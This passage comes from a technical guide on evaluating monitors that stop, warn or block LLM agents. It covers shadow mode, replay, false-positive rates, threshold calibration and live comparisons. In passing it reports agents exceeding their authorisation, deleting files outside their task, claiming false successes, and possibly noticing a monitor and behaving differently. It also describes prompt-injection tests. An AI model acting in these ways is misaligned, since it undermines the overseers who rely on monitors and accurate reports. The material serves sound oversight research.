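Once the runs are complete, the team can test other stopping rules on them with almost no extra computation. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) did this with a pair of agents that answer questions from supplied documents. One agent writes a draft, the other criticises it, and the first revises. The study generated six rounds of drafts for each question, then worked out where each rule would have stopped, so every rule was tested on the same drafts.

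The main rule converts each draft into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stops when two revisions in a row have barely changed that meaning. For the question "Are both Cypress and Ajuga genera?", it stopped after round 4, when the answer had grown from 16 words to 162.

Stopping this pair of agents differs from a kill, because the system returns its latest draft instead of failing. Replay can handle this if the team has saved and scored the intermediate work, as Cim and colleagues did with their patches. Shrivastava had an AI judge score each distinct draft once on a scale from 0 to 1, so two rules that stopped at the same round got the same score. The table compares the results on the 60 test questions with always running six rounds, which scored 0.670.

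| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Change in tokens | Change in quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after round 1 | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Stop after round 3 | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Stop when the meaning settles | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Also consult an AI judge every round | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Pick the best round in hindsight | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

The paper concludes that stopping early is "both cheap and safe". The savings are clear, but the evidence for safety is weaker. The study set its non-inferiority margin, the largest acceptable loss, at 0.02 before the test. The rule that stops when the meaning settles lost only 0.004 on average, but the scores varied too much between questions to rule out a loss of more than 0.02. Judging by the published p-value, ruling that out would have taken about three times as many questions, assuming the same average loss and spread.

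The only practical rule that passed this test was the crudest, which returned the first draft. This result may not carry over to long coding tasks. Short factual answers may gain little from revision, and the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote, critiqued and judged the answers. Still, including the crudest rule added almost no work, and without it the rule based on meaning would have looked much better.

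Replay also has limits. Runs capped at 100 steps can't show what would happen with 200. The logs must also contain whatever the monitor reads, although a team with access to the model can recover some of it later. *Doomed from the Start*, which also tested its monitor on stored runs, obtained the model's internal activations by feeding the logged text back through the model. If a team tries fifty rules on the same runs, the best one will look better than it is, so the team should choose the rule on some tasks and report its result on others. Shrivastava tuned the thresholds on 20 separate questions.

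Companies use the same idea for spending limits. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes PayPal's gateway for its staff's AI use, which keeps a running total of spending per person and model. An administrator can apply a draft budget to the current totals and see whom it would block. A new budget then starts in shadow mode, where the gateway reports usage against it but blocks nobody. Spending totals don't include task outcomes, so a team has to link spending to outcomes to find out how many successful tasks the budget would have cut off.

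### Continuing from the moment of the trip

A completed run can't show what would have happened if the monitor had warned the agent, because the agent never read a warning. To find out, the team can save the agent's state when the monitor trips and start new continuations from that state, some with the warning and some without, so that both groups have the same history up to that point.

The largest study of this kind is *RESCUE*, which used AI models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recorded 1,562 runs and saved the complete state of the simulator and the controlling model every 8 or 10 steps. They then ran 128,340 continuations from these checkpoints. In some, the robot carried on, while in others it first went through a fixed recovery routine of freezing, sometimes letting go of the object, and pulling back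 before it resumed the task.

They called a checkpoint recoverable if a cautious estimate put the chance of success from there at 50% or more. One of the controlling models failed 66 runs on the main benchmark. Of these, 14 had a checkpoint that was recoverable by carrying on, 33 had one that was recoverable with the recovery routine, and 34 had one that was recoverable by at least one of these. For a second model, carrying on and the routine each gave a recoverable checkpoint in 25 of 55 failed runs. In two set-ups with a deliberately weakened model, the routine lowered the number of failed runs with a recoverable checkpoint, from 50 to 43 of 51 in one and from 51 to 41 of 87 in the other. So a response that helps one agent may not help another.

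These counts depend on how much randomness the continuations contain. The study added small random errors to the arm's movements. Without them, carrying on rescued none of the 61 failed runs that could be replayed exactly, because the robot repeated its failure, while the recovery routine still gave a recoverable checkpoint in 31. A language-model agent usually behaves somewhat randomly even without added errors, so one completed run shows only one of the ways it could have continued. One continuation per trip is enough to estimate an average over many trips. Repeated continuations are useful for estimating the chance of success at a particular trip, or how that chance changes during a run.

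In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) applied the method to language-model agents, mainly on household tasks in a text-based simulation. They replayed each recorded run up to a chosen point and discarded any replay that differed from the original. From that point, they tried continuing, handing the task to an expert, and quitting. They scored each option by its success minus penalties for the handover and extra steps, with quitting scored as zero.

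Among the cases with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, a handover was the best choice in 46% and quitting in 48%. The failure score mixed these two kinds of case, so no threshold on it could separate them. Shadow mode would correctly show that most of these runs fail when left alone, but not which ones an expert could save.

The expert in that part of the study was idealised, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over from a much smaller model. The agents solved 45% of the tasks when the controller was trained on the outcomes of the continuations, and it handed 35% of the tasks to GPT-5.4. A controller trained only to predict failure handed over 48%, but the agents solved only 37%. Both controllers could also quit a task, and the study did not measure how much of the gain came from better handovers and how much from better decisions to quit.

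Collecting both the continuation and the handover cost about twice as much as collecting the continuation alone. In a further experiment, collecting only a quarter of the additional continuations, chosen where the controller was least certain, preserved 92% of the benefit.

Continuations are only valid if the restored state matches the original. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues replayed 3,000 checkpoints and reproduced the recorded arm movements exactly every time. But a stricter check found that the robot's observations did not match in the tests with sensor noise, and they had to rerun the affected continuations. Agents that use outside services are harder to restore. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe to Resume?* that restoring an agent's checkpoint does not undo its emails, payments or changes to remote databases. The test has to reset those as well, or use stand-ins for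 them.

The two methods cover different responses to a trip:

| Response to a trip | Completed runs | Continuations from the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Kill | Enough | Unnecessary |
| Stop and submit the current work | Enough, if the team saved and scored that work | Unnecessary |
| Restart from scratch | Enough only with other runs of the same task | No help, since the restart discards the saved state |
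| Restart with some of the earlier work | Not enough | Needed, as new runs that start with that work |
| Warning, or undoing the last step | Not enough | Needed |
| Handover | Not enough | Needed, with the person or model that will really take over |

If a live monitor can warn an agent more than once, it must stay active during the continuations. Otherwise, the test measures only the effect of the first warning.

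### Restarts

Restarting a flagged run from scratch amounts to running the agent again on the same task, so a team may be able to estimate the restart's chance of success from runs it already has. An A/A comparison with five passes provides four other runs of the same task, and the share of those four that succeeded is the estimate. This assumes that the restart gets a full new budget and that nothing carries over from the first attempt.

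The shortcut fails when the new attempt inherits earlier work, as in the restarts that offered the agent the stopped run's edits. The gain from those restarts also depends partly on having a recording that continues past the point where the monitor tripped. To avoid saving a half-finished change, Wang and colleagues replayed the stopped run to the first edit at or after that point, continued until the agent had stopped editing for several steps, and took the edits from there. The new attempt could therefore receive work that the first agent did after the monitor would have stopped it. A live system would have to let the flagged agent keep working for a while and spend compute on those steps, or pass on less finished edits.

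In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated the value of restarts from ordinary logs without running any, assuming that each new attempt would be like a fresh run. In the main set-up, 13.7% of runs failed, and a reset used about as many resources as ten typical successful runs. Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would use more resources than it saved if it also reset more than about 3% of the runs that would have succeeded. For one real monitor, which tripped when the robot arm had stopped making progress, the limit was 1.0%, but it reset 7.25%. The 3% limit should not be applied to software agents, because starting a fresh container takes far fewer resources than resetting a robot. But the same monitor still used more resources than it saved when a reset used only as many as two typical runs.

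### When the monitor is already killing runs

When a monitor stops a run, the team can't see how that run would have ended, so it can't tell whether the stop was right. The run ends as a failure even if it would have succeeded. If the team counts stopped runs as confirmed failures, every stop will seem correct. Retraining the monitor on those labels makes the problem worse, because the new version learns to stop the same kinds of run as the old one.

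Letting a small random share of flagged runs continue shows roughly how many would have succeeded without the monitor. Suppose the monitor flags 400 runs in a month and the software lets a random 10% continue. If 8 of those 40 runs succeed, about 20% of the flags are false, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 35%. Each run that continues represents ten flagged runs, so about 80 of the 400 would have succeeded if left alone. The monitor stopped about 72 of those, and the other 8 were allowed to finish.

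That interval is wide. Narrowing it to about 5 points either way takes around 250 released runs, or 2,500 trips at a 10% release rate. A team with few trips should release a larger share of them, perhaps half in the first weeks.

The software must make the random choice after the trip, without regard to anything about the run. If an engineer picks runs that look promising, the estimate will be too high. The release rate may differ between kinds of trip, for example 50% for suspected loops and 5% for runs over budget, as long as the team records each rate and uses it to weight the results. Released runs also need the same budget as an unmonitored run, or some will fail for lack of time.

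### A production system that began in shadow mode

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a monitor that went through a shadow phase under rules fixed in advance. The monitor reads the digests and analyses that a set of agents produces each day, looking for internal errors that a model has turned into fluent but false content, such as an error page that became a report about a "platform crisis". Five fixed rules check the text first, and an AI judge examines anything they flag. The deployment shows what a shadow phase can catch, but it gives no estimate of lost task success because the monitor doesn't stop runs. When active, it lowers quality scores and alerts a person.

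In the first production run, a rule meant to catch repeated filler text wrongly flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources repeated for good reason. In active mode, this false alarm would have recurred every day. Wu corrected the rule the same day, and the monitor then flagged nothing during a registered shadow period of 26 days. At 95% confidence, that result is still compatible with false alarms on up to about one day in nine.

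Before reading the shadow data, Wu set three conditions for activating the monitor: it had to have no uncorrected systematic false alarm, cost almost nothing on quiet days, and have found either a real problem or nothing. The last condition is generous, because a monitor that never flags anything would meet it. The monitor flagged nothing on 12 recorded days of active use, so Wu reported its precision as undefined. By early October, it had flagged nothing on 56 further days. In offline tests, the fixed rules had caught all six known failures but none of four others that differed from the failures they were built for. The lack of flags could mean that the agents made no such errors or that the monitor missed them.

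While preparing for the switch, Wu also found two faults in the test. For about two months, automated software tests had been writing roughly three fake failures a day into the production record, which was the evidence for the decision. The program that started the monitor also never loaded the file with the on/off setting, so switching the monitor on would have changed nothing. On the first active day, a third fault kept the monitor's findings from affecting the quality scores, although the report indicated that they did. A team leaving shadow mode should therefore deliberately trip the monitor and check that the run stops.

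### When shadow mode gives the wrong answer

Shadow mode relies on the agent behaving as it would without the monitor. This fails if the agent notices the monitor, for instance by finding its log among the working files, or if the monitor adds text to the agent's context, as the self-estimates in *BAGEN* may do. Every shadow run then includes the disturbance, so the measured loss leaves out its effect. Comparing the requests sent to the model, as Renor did, would reveal the extra text, but measuring the effect of that text requires a live comparison with agents that have no monitor.

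Delay causes a similar error. In a benchmark of its core functions, PayPal's gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds per request and at most 11 milliseconds to 99% of requests. Over 100 model calls, that is about a second, which hardly matters. But a monitor that takes ten seconds at each of 100 steps adds nearly 17 minutes, or 14% of a two-hour limit. If the monitor runs in the background during the shadow phase but holds up the agent in live use, the shadow results will leave out the failures of runs that the delay pushes past the limit. The team can estimate this loss by counting the successful runs that finished with less time to spare than the monitor would have used.

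Some flagged runs are too dangerous to continue on the live system, such as one that is about to delete customer data. The team can let these runs finish in an isolated copy of the system, with fake accounts and no outside connections. The outcomes are informative only if the copy is realistic enough for the agent to complete its task there. Without such a copy, the monitor should stop these runs even during the shadow phase, and the team should report the loss in success rate as a range. Suppose the monitor stops 10 of 1,000 runs for safety, and stopping the other flagged runs would have lowered the success rate by 3 percentage points. The total loss is then between 3 points, if all 10 runs would have failed anyway, and 4 points, if all 10 would have succeeded.

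## Scoring the trips: precision, false positives and thresholds

A shadow test produces two facts about every run: whether the monitor tripped and whether the agent succeeded. For the test of 500 tasks described above, the counts are:

| | Monitor tripped | Monitor did not trip | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run failed | 45 | 155 | 200 |
| Run succeeded | 15 | 285 | 300 |
| All | 60 | 440 | 500 |

### The basic measures

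$$\text{trip precision} = \frac{\text{tripped runs that failed}}{\text{all tripped runs}} = \frac{45}{60} = 75\%$$

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{tripped runs that succeeded}}{\text{all successful runs}} = \frac{15}{300} = 5\%$$

$$\text{success recall} = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} = 95\%$$

$$\text{share of failures caught} = \frac{\text{tripped runs that failed}}{\text{all failed runs}} = \frac{45}{200} = 22.5\%$$

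The false-positive rate multiplied by the agent's success rate gives the 3-point loss from kills calculated earlier. Precision matters to someone who has just seen a trip and wants to know how likely it is to be right. People sometimes use "false positives" for the share of trips that were false, which is 25% here, so the term is ambiguous unless the denominator is given. Accuracy, the share of all runs that the monitor classified correctly, is 66% in this test, compared with 60% for a monitor that never trips.

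None of these measures shows when the trip came. A trip at the last step of a failing run counts as fully correct but saves nothing. Felicia, Eniolade and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, propose three measures of timing, using runs of coding agents in which some agents break a rule, for instance by deleting files outside their task. The early intervention rate is the share of rule-breaking runs that the monitor flags at or before the first violation. The intervention gap is the average number of steps from the first violation to the trip, counting early trips as zero. The third is the share of tokens saved:

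$$\text{tokens saved} = 1 - \frac{\text{tokens used up to the trip}}{\text{tokens in the complete run}}$$

A language model that judged each step had an early intervention rate of 59%, against 26% for a simple pattern matcher, though their accuracies were much closer, at 63% and 56%. Both violation-based measures are easy to misread. A monitor that trips at step 1 of every run has a perfect early intervention rate. The gap is undefined for runs the monitor never flags, so a monitor that catches few violations can still have a small average gap. One of the detectors flagged only 18% of the rule-breaking runs in time, yet its average gap was a quarter of a step. For failure predictors, which usually have no labelled moment when the run went wrong, the tokens or money left when the monitor trips are easier to use.

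### Why AUROC doesn't settle the matter

Many monitors give each run a risk score and trip when the score passes a threshold. Papers usually report the score's AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen failing run scores above a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. It averages over every possible threshold, but a live monitor uses only one, normally set high enough that few successful runs exceed it.

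Two monitors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of failures at the same false positive rate. In a hypothetical example, monitor A scores 60% of failing runs above every success, and the other 40% have the same score distribution as successes. Monitor B scores 60% of successful runs below every failure, and the other 40% have the same score distribution as failures. Both have an AUROC of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. If each threshold is set so that 5% of successful runs trip, monitor A catches 62% of failures and monitor B catches 12.5%. Monitor B's false trips all come from the 40% of successes that score like failures, so the threshold trips an eighth of that group and therefore an eighth of failures.

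Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a similar gap in a test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads. The monitor used a small model's internal activations to predict whether the agent would follow the planted instructions. Its AUROC over single attempts was 0.92. Gao then grouped every ten attempts at the same task into one case and used separate data to set a threshold meant to raise false alarms in at most 5% of cases. At that threshold, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once. Gao considers the test too small because the plan called for 40 such cases, but the result is still a reason not to judge a monitor by AUROC alone.

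A monitor with a higher AUROC can perform worse at low false-alarm rates. In an exploratory test on predicting refusals, Gao retrained a monitor to concentrate on those rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but with false alarms limited to 10%, the share of refusals it caught rose from 78% to 81% and its false alarms fell.

### What happens when the agent improves

Precision depends on how often the agent fails. The monitor in the earlier example of a thousand runs caught 30% of failures and tripped on 5% of successes. At those rates, 1,000 runs of agents with different success rates would give:

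| Agent's success rate | Failures caught | False trips | Trip precision | Success lost to kills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 120 | 30 | 80% | 3.0 points |
| 80% | 60 | 40 | 60% | 4.0 points |
| 90% | 30 | 45 | 40% | 4.5 points |

The monitor is the same in every row. A better agent simply leaves fewer failures to catch and more successes to stop by mistake. With $p$ for the success rate, $c$ for the share of failures caught and $f$ for the false-positive rate,

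$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{c}{f} \times \frac{1-p}{p}$$

A team that upgrades its agent's model should therefore score the monitor again. The formula alone isn't enough, because $c$ and $f$ may also change if the new model fails in different ways.

A monitor that trips at random has a precision equal to the agent's overall failure rate, so precision should be reported alongside that rate. In the table, the 80% precision is twice the failure rate and the 40% precision is four times it. The monitor does better than random in both cases, but most of its trips in the last row are still wrong.

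*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested a monitor that did worse than random. It withheld the agent's answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. GPT-4o-mini attempted the same simulated tasks, such as booking appointments, with and without this monitor, and a program could check the results on 475 of them. The monitor withheld answers on 186 tasks. Without it, the agent had failed 100 of these, so the precision was 0.54. But the agent had failed 70% of all the tasks without the monitor, so withholding 186 answers at random would have caught about 130 errors. With the monitor, the number of correct answers fell from 144 to 41.

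Gurram compared separate runs, so ordinary variation between runs affects the precision. Two identical runs of this agent disagreed on about 15% of labels. That variation should make a monitor's advantage harder to see but not turn it into a disadvantage. A likelier cause of the disadvantage is that the rules could not catch answers the agent made up without calling any tool, a common failure in this set-up.

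Scoring each rule separately would have helped. On a larger set of 600 tasks with cruder labels and a failure rate of 0.56, the tool-error rule had a precision of 0.85 and the number rule 0.24. The number rule was tripping on list numbering and parts of dates.

A monitor can also do much better than random and still be too imprecise to justify stopping a run. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, trained simple text classifiers to find false successes, in which a customer-service agent claims to have finished a task but the database shows otherwise. False successes made up about 7% of the runs in the comparison. When the classifier flagged the riskiest 5% of runs, its precision was 72% and it caught half of the false successes. Precision fell to 50% when it flagged 10% of runs, and to 31% when it flagged 20%, although it then caught 89% of the false successes. Advani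 recommends using the classifier to choose which runs a person should review, not to act on its own.

### How sure a monitor should be before it stops a run

The right threshold depends on what a solved task is worth. Let $q$ be the run's chance of success if left alone, $V$ the value of a solved task and $C$ the cost of finishing the run. Continuing is worth $qV - C$ on average, so a monitor that can only kill should stop the run when

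$$q < \frac{C}{V}$$

If a solved task is worth $20 and finishing the run costs $1.50, the monitor should stop only runs with less than a 7.5% chance of success.

The monitor in the table has 80% precision at best. At that precision, each kill saves $1.50 but loses $4 on average, because 20% of the stopped runs would have succeeded and been worth $20 each. The monitor would need 92.5% precision to break even. If it still caught 30% of failures, its false-positive rate could be at most 1.6% for the agent that succeeds 60% of the time and 0.27% for the one that succeeds 90% of the time.

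Precision is also an average over all trips, so a monitor with 95% precision may be stopping some runs that had almost no chance of success and others that had a 20% chance. It is better to sort the shadow runs by score, find the success rate in each score band, and set the threshold where that rate crosses 7.5%.

$C$ includes only money not yet spent, so the threshold should fall as the run goes on. It is 15% with 3 dollars still to spend and 0.5% with 10 cents still to spend, at which point there is hardly ever a reason to stop.

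The option to restart raises the threshold, by an amount that depends on whether the team can still restart after the current run fails. Suppose a fresh attempt costs 3 dollars and succeeds 40% of the time, so it is worth 5 dollars on average after that cost. If the team can afford only one of finishing the current run or restarting, it should restart when $20q - 1.50 < 5$, which means the current run's chance of success, $q$, is below 32.5%. If it can finish the run and restart only if that run fails, the threshold is only 10%. Possible damage also raises the threshold. A 1% chance of causing 100 dollars of damage adds a dollar to the expected cost of continuing and moves the original threshold from 7.5% to 12.5%.

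### False trips over many checks

Even rare false trips add up over a long run, as in the earlier calculation for Anthropic's action classifier. If each check has an independent chance $a$ of a false trip, the chance of at least one in $k$ checks is $1-(1-a)^k$. Gao calculates that a 5% rate per check becomes a 23% chance of at least one false trip after 5 checks, 40% after 10 and 64% after 20. To keep that chance at 5% over 20 independent checks, the rate per check could be only 0.26%. Real false trips tend to cluster in certain runs, so the chance of at least one usually grows more slowly than the formula predicts.

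The team can set the threshold by calibrating on whole runs. It records the highest risk score from any check in each successful run, then picks a threshold that 95% of these maximum scores stay below. This gives a false-positive rate of about 5% per run, however many checks there are. With a small sample, though, the threshold may be too low by chance.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, add a margin for that. Their method picks one of the sorted maximum scores, far enough up the list that the true false-positive rate stays below a limit $\alpha$ except with a small probability $\delta$. This takes at least

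$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

successful runs, which is 59 when both values are 5%. With fewer, the method sets the threshold to infinity and the monitor never trips. Gao reached this point in a test on web agents, where only 23 independent calibration cases were available and even a 10% limit required 29.

E-valuator also changes the score. At each step, it estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one, and it trips when this ratio reaches a threshold. If the ratio were exact, a threshold of $1/\alpha$, or 20 for a 5% limit on false positives, would work without calibration. During a successful run, the ratio would behave like a gambler's money in a fair game, and a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. Statisticians call such a running measure of evidence an e-process. But e-valuator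 has to learn the ratio from data, and a variant of the $1/\alpha$ rule exceeded the limit on two of the three datasets in the main comparison, while the calibrated threshold stayed within it on all three.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, the results at a limit of 40% were:

| Stopping rule | False-positive rate | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if the raw success score falls below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
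| Raw score with a threshold calibrated on whole runs | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

E-valuator clearly made better use of the allowance, but a 40% limit is far too loose for most purposes. On a set of mathematics problems, E-valuator used 84% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%. That is about 2% fewer tokens per solved problem, not counting the compute used by the model that scores each step.

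Sadhuka and colleagues also show that accurate probabilities alone don't solve the problem. Suppose an agent would succeed in 100 of 1,000 runs if none were stopped, and the monitor correctly gives 800 of the runs a 5% chance of success. Stopping those 800 gives a precision of 95%, because 760 of them would have failed, but it also stops 40 of the 100 runs that would have succeeded.

CRC Monitor, by Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, is simpler. It trips when the latest score alone crosses a threshold, but the threshold still limits false alarms over the whole run. CRC stands for conformal risk control, a way of using past cases to limit the error rate on new ones. In its standard form, the method adds one imaginary false trip to the count and requires

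$$\frac{\text{false trips} + 1}{\text{successful runs} + 1} \le \text{limit}$$

A 5% limit then needs only 19 successful runs. But the guarantee is weaker because it holds on average across calibration samples, so the threshold from any one sample may give a false-positive rate above the limit. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) also offers a high-probability version, which sets a stricter threshold and typically needs more data.

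*A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* compares CRC Monitor with e-valuator at a 20% limit on false alarms. On mathematics solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, CRC Monitor caught about 75% of the wrong ones and e-valuator about 76%, but CRC Monitor tripped earlier, after 40% of the reasoning on average compared with 49%. On conversations designed to draw out harmful replies, CRC Monitor caught 32% of the harmful ones and e-valuator caught 54%. The history of scores seems to matter more in these conversations. For an agent that solves 60% of its tasks, a 20% limit allows the success rate to fall by up to 12 percentage points.

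These guarantees cover only the events used for calibration. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) limits false alarms about a drift in its signal, and recommends a further calibration step if wrong answers must also be limited. The guarantees also require new runs to resemble those used for calibration. In the prompt-injection test, thresholds that should have produced at most 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20% on new tasks, more than chance would plausibly explain. Gao also found that a low overall rate can hide a higher rate in one group of cases. One monitor had false alarms in 2 of 75 cases, but both were among the 14 that used Slack.

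### When there are no false trips

Suppose a monitor trips on none of 50 successful runs. Its true false-positive rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no false trips in $n$ independent successes is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval:

$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Successful runs, none tripped | False-positive rate could be as high as |
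|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Showing a success recall of 99% therefore takes 299 successes with no false trips. One false trip raises that to 473. Since only successful runs count, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time needs about 500 runs to produce 299 successes, and one that succeeds 20% of the time needs about 1,500. The successes should come from many different tasks, not from repeats of a few easy ones. Showing that a monitor meets the 0.27% false-positive limit calculated above for the 90% agent would take about 1,100 successes with no false trips.

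Precision is hard to estimate from a small number of trips. If 16 of 20 tripped runs fail, the estimated precision is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%. That is too wide to tell whether the monitor meets a 92.5% standard.

### When the labels are wrong

All these measures require knowing which runs failed. When tests or a database can't show this, teams often have a language model judge the transcript. Advani tested whether five such judges, with five prompts each, could tell false successes from real ones. No combination had an AUROC above 0.65, and giving three of the judges the full task specification didn't raise them above that level. The judges tended to rely on the agent's confident closing message, which false successes also have.

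Even random labelling errors make it hard to confirm a low false-positive rate. Suppose the agent succeeds in 600 of 1,000 runs, the monitor trips on 120 of the failures and none of the successes, and the judge mislabels a random 10% of runs. The judge will label about 580 runs as successes, including about 12 of the 120 failures the monitor caught. The monitor's false-positive rate will therefore appear to be 2.1% (12/580) when it is actually zero.

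Systematic grading errors can change whether a monitor appears to beat random stopping. An earlier version of Gurram's study graded answers by matching words against stored references, which only described the task. The monitor's precision was 0.66 against a failure rate of 0.56, so it seemed to beat random stopping. The result of 0.54 precision against a 0.70 failure rate came from a program that worked out which tool calls each task required and checked the answers against the tools' real output. The two sets of tasks overlap but aren't identical.

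Language-model judges did little better as a standard. Their agreement with three human annotators ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, depending on the model and prompt, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators agreed closely with each other, but they had the same vague references. Their majority disagreed with the program in 18 cases. The tools' output supported the program in 16 of those cases and the annotators in none. A team that checks labels by hand should give reviewers the correct answer and have them check both the apparent false trips and some tripped runs that the judge marked as failures.

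### Monitors that block single actions

The benign-block rate is the share of harmless actions that a monitor blocks. It is the counterpart of the false-positive rate for monitors that block actions instead of ending runs. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* for a common problem in automated IT work. An agent reads a record and decides to change it, but someone else alters the data first. Often this makes no difference, but sometimes it makes the planned change unsafe, for instance when an approval has been withdrawn.

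One study tested three guards on 1,600 harmless alterations each. A guard that blocked the agent after any change anywhere in the system stopped all of its actions. One that compared the record's version number stopped 80%. The third checked only the conditions that made the action safe, such as a valid approval, and stopped none. All three prevented every unsafe write under the conditions the test was designed around, so they would have scored the same on a test of safety alone. Across all the scripted trials, safe completion was 29% with the first guard, 38% with the second and 74% with the third. The third guard missed all five extra hazards that its list of conditions didn't cover. The rates of 80% and 100% depend on the mix of alterations in the test, so they don't predict the rates in a real system.

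False-positive rates over whole runs can be high too. Zheng and colleagues cite a set of formal monitors that caught most attacks but tripped on 29.3% of harmless runs.

The 0.4% false-alarm rate mentioned earlier is Anthropic's published figure for the action classifier in its coding agent. It comes from 10,000 real tool calls, according to gu-log (2026), a summary of Anthropic's post. The classifier's fast first stage wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and a second stage clears most of them. The second stage also clears some overeager actions that the first stage caught, which raises the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic had only 52 real examples of overeager actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

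*Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested the same system on tasks that deliberately left it unclear how far the agent was allowed to go. The system blocked 22 of 111 harmless actions, or 19.8%, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Among the harmless actions that reached the classifier, the rate was 31.9%. Anthropic explains that fixed rules allow most actions, such as file reads, before they reach the classifier.

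In the published counts, the system blocked 49 actions, 27 of which went beyond what the user had authorised, a precision of 55%. Because 56% of all the actions in the test did so, the system was no more precise than blocking at random. The labels came mainly from another Claude model, with some human checking, and the tasks were unusually ambiguous, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary use. It does show that a system with a false-positive rate of 0.4% can have a very different rate on harder work.

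Neither figure measures what share of otherwise successful tasks fail because of the monitor. Anthropic says that after a block, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user, and that the software returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A false block therefore lowers task success only if the agent can't work around it. Measuring how often that happens requires running the same tasks with the monitor on and off.

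## Comparing runs with and without the monitor

Shadow mode alone can't show how a run would end after a warning, an undone step, a restart or a handover. A team could test these responses from a saved state, but many agents work on systems that the team can't rewind. A monitor may also change the agent's behaviour before it trips, by slowing the agent down or adding text to its context. In these cases the team needs a live comparison, in which the agent attempts the same tasks with and without the monitor.

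A shadow test is still worth running first, because it estimates the most harm the response could do. If the monitor affects only the runs on which it trips, no response can lose more successes than killing those runs would. In the earlier test of 500 tasks, that maximum loss was 3 points, or 4.9 points at the upper end of the interval. A team that can accept that loss needs a live comparison only to find out whether the response helps.

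### Setting up the comparison

Before the first run, the team should settle its outcome, its tasks, the largest loss it will accept and its method of analysis. Otherwise it may pick whichever combination favours the monitor. If the monitor is meant to prevent harm, the team should measure both harm and task success. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, tested defences on a benchmark of 400 attacks against tool-using agents. One defence, a warning wrapped around the task, cut the attacks' success rate against Llama-3.1-8B by more than 20 percentage points, but it also cut the agent's success at the user's task from 50.5% to 17.0%.

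The comparison needs tasks on which the success rate can rise or fall. *DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) describes a cheap way to compare two versions of a coding agent. The developer freezes a small set of tasks before the first comparison and checks that the unmodified agent scores neither near 0% nor near 100% on them. If the agent solves almost none of the tasks, a monitor can hardly lower its success rate. The monitor's effect will usually look larger on such a set than on the team's ordinary work, so the measured loss is a poor forecast of the loss in production.

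Both arms must use the same harness, the software that builds the agent's context, runs its tools and decides when to stop. A published score can't replace a control arm because scores can vary with the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites results in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro in one harness and 55.4% in another.

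The order in which an agent sees its tools can also affect the results. In Bounite and Iklassov's benchmark, that order depended on a random seed that the software left unset. Changing only the seed reversed up to 17% of an agent's results and moved the attacks' success rate by up to 5 percentage points. Their remedy is to draw several orders at random and use each one in both arms.

Each task should be run several times with the monitor and several times without it, in random order, close together in time and on the same machines. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, tested software that briefly takes over a simulated robot arm when it stalls. They launched the same 324 pairs of episodes eleven times with identical code. The uncorrected robot's success rate varied by 14.5 points between launches, more than they could explain by chance,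 and they did not identify a cause. If a test ran all the monitored episodes one week and the unmonitored ones the next, a shift that large could hide most effects a monitor is likely to have.

Every run that starts should stay in the analysis. If a slow monitor pushes a run past its time limit, the monitor caused the failure, and dropping the run as "incomplete" would hide it. Crashes of the test software are harder to classify. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), which compares ways to rescue failed runs of multi-agent systems, counts them as failures. Bounite and Iklassov give them a separate verdict, because in four passes over their benchmark the server rejected every request and the benchmark scored every attack as failed. Either rule is defensible if the team chooses it in advance, reports the crashes in each arm, and checks whether the conclusion holds both when all crashes count as successes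 and when all count as failures.

### McNemar's test and the bootstrap

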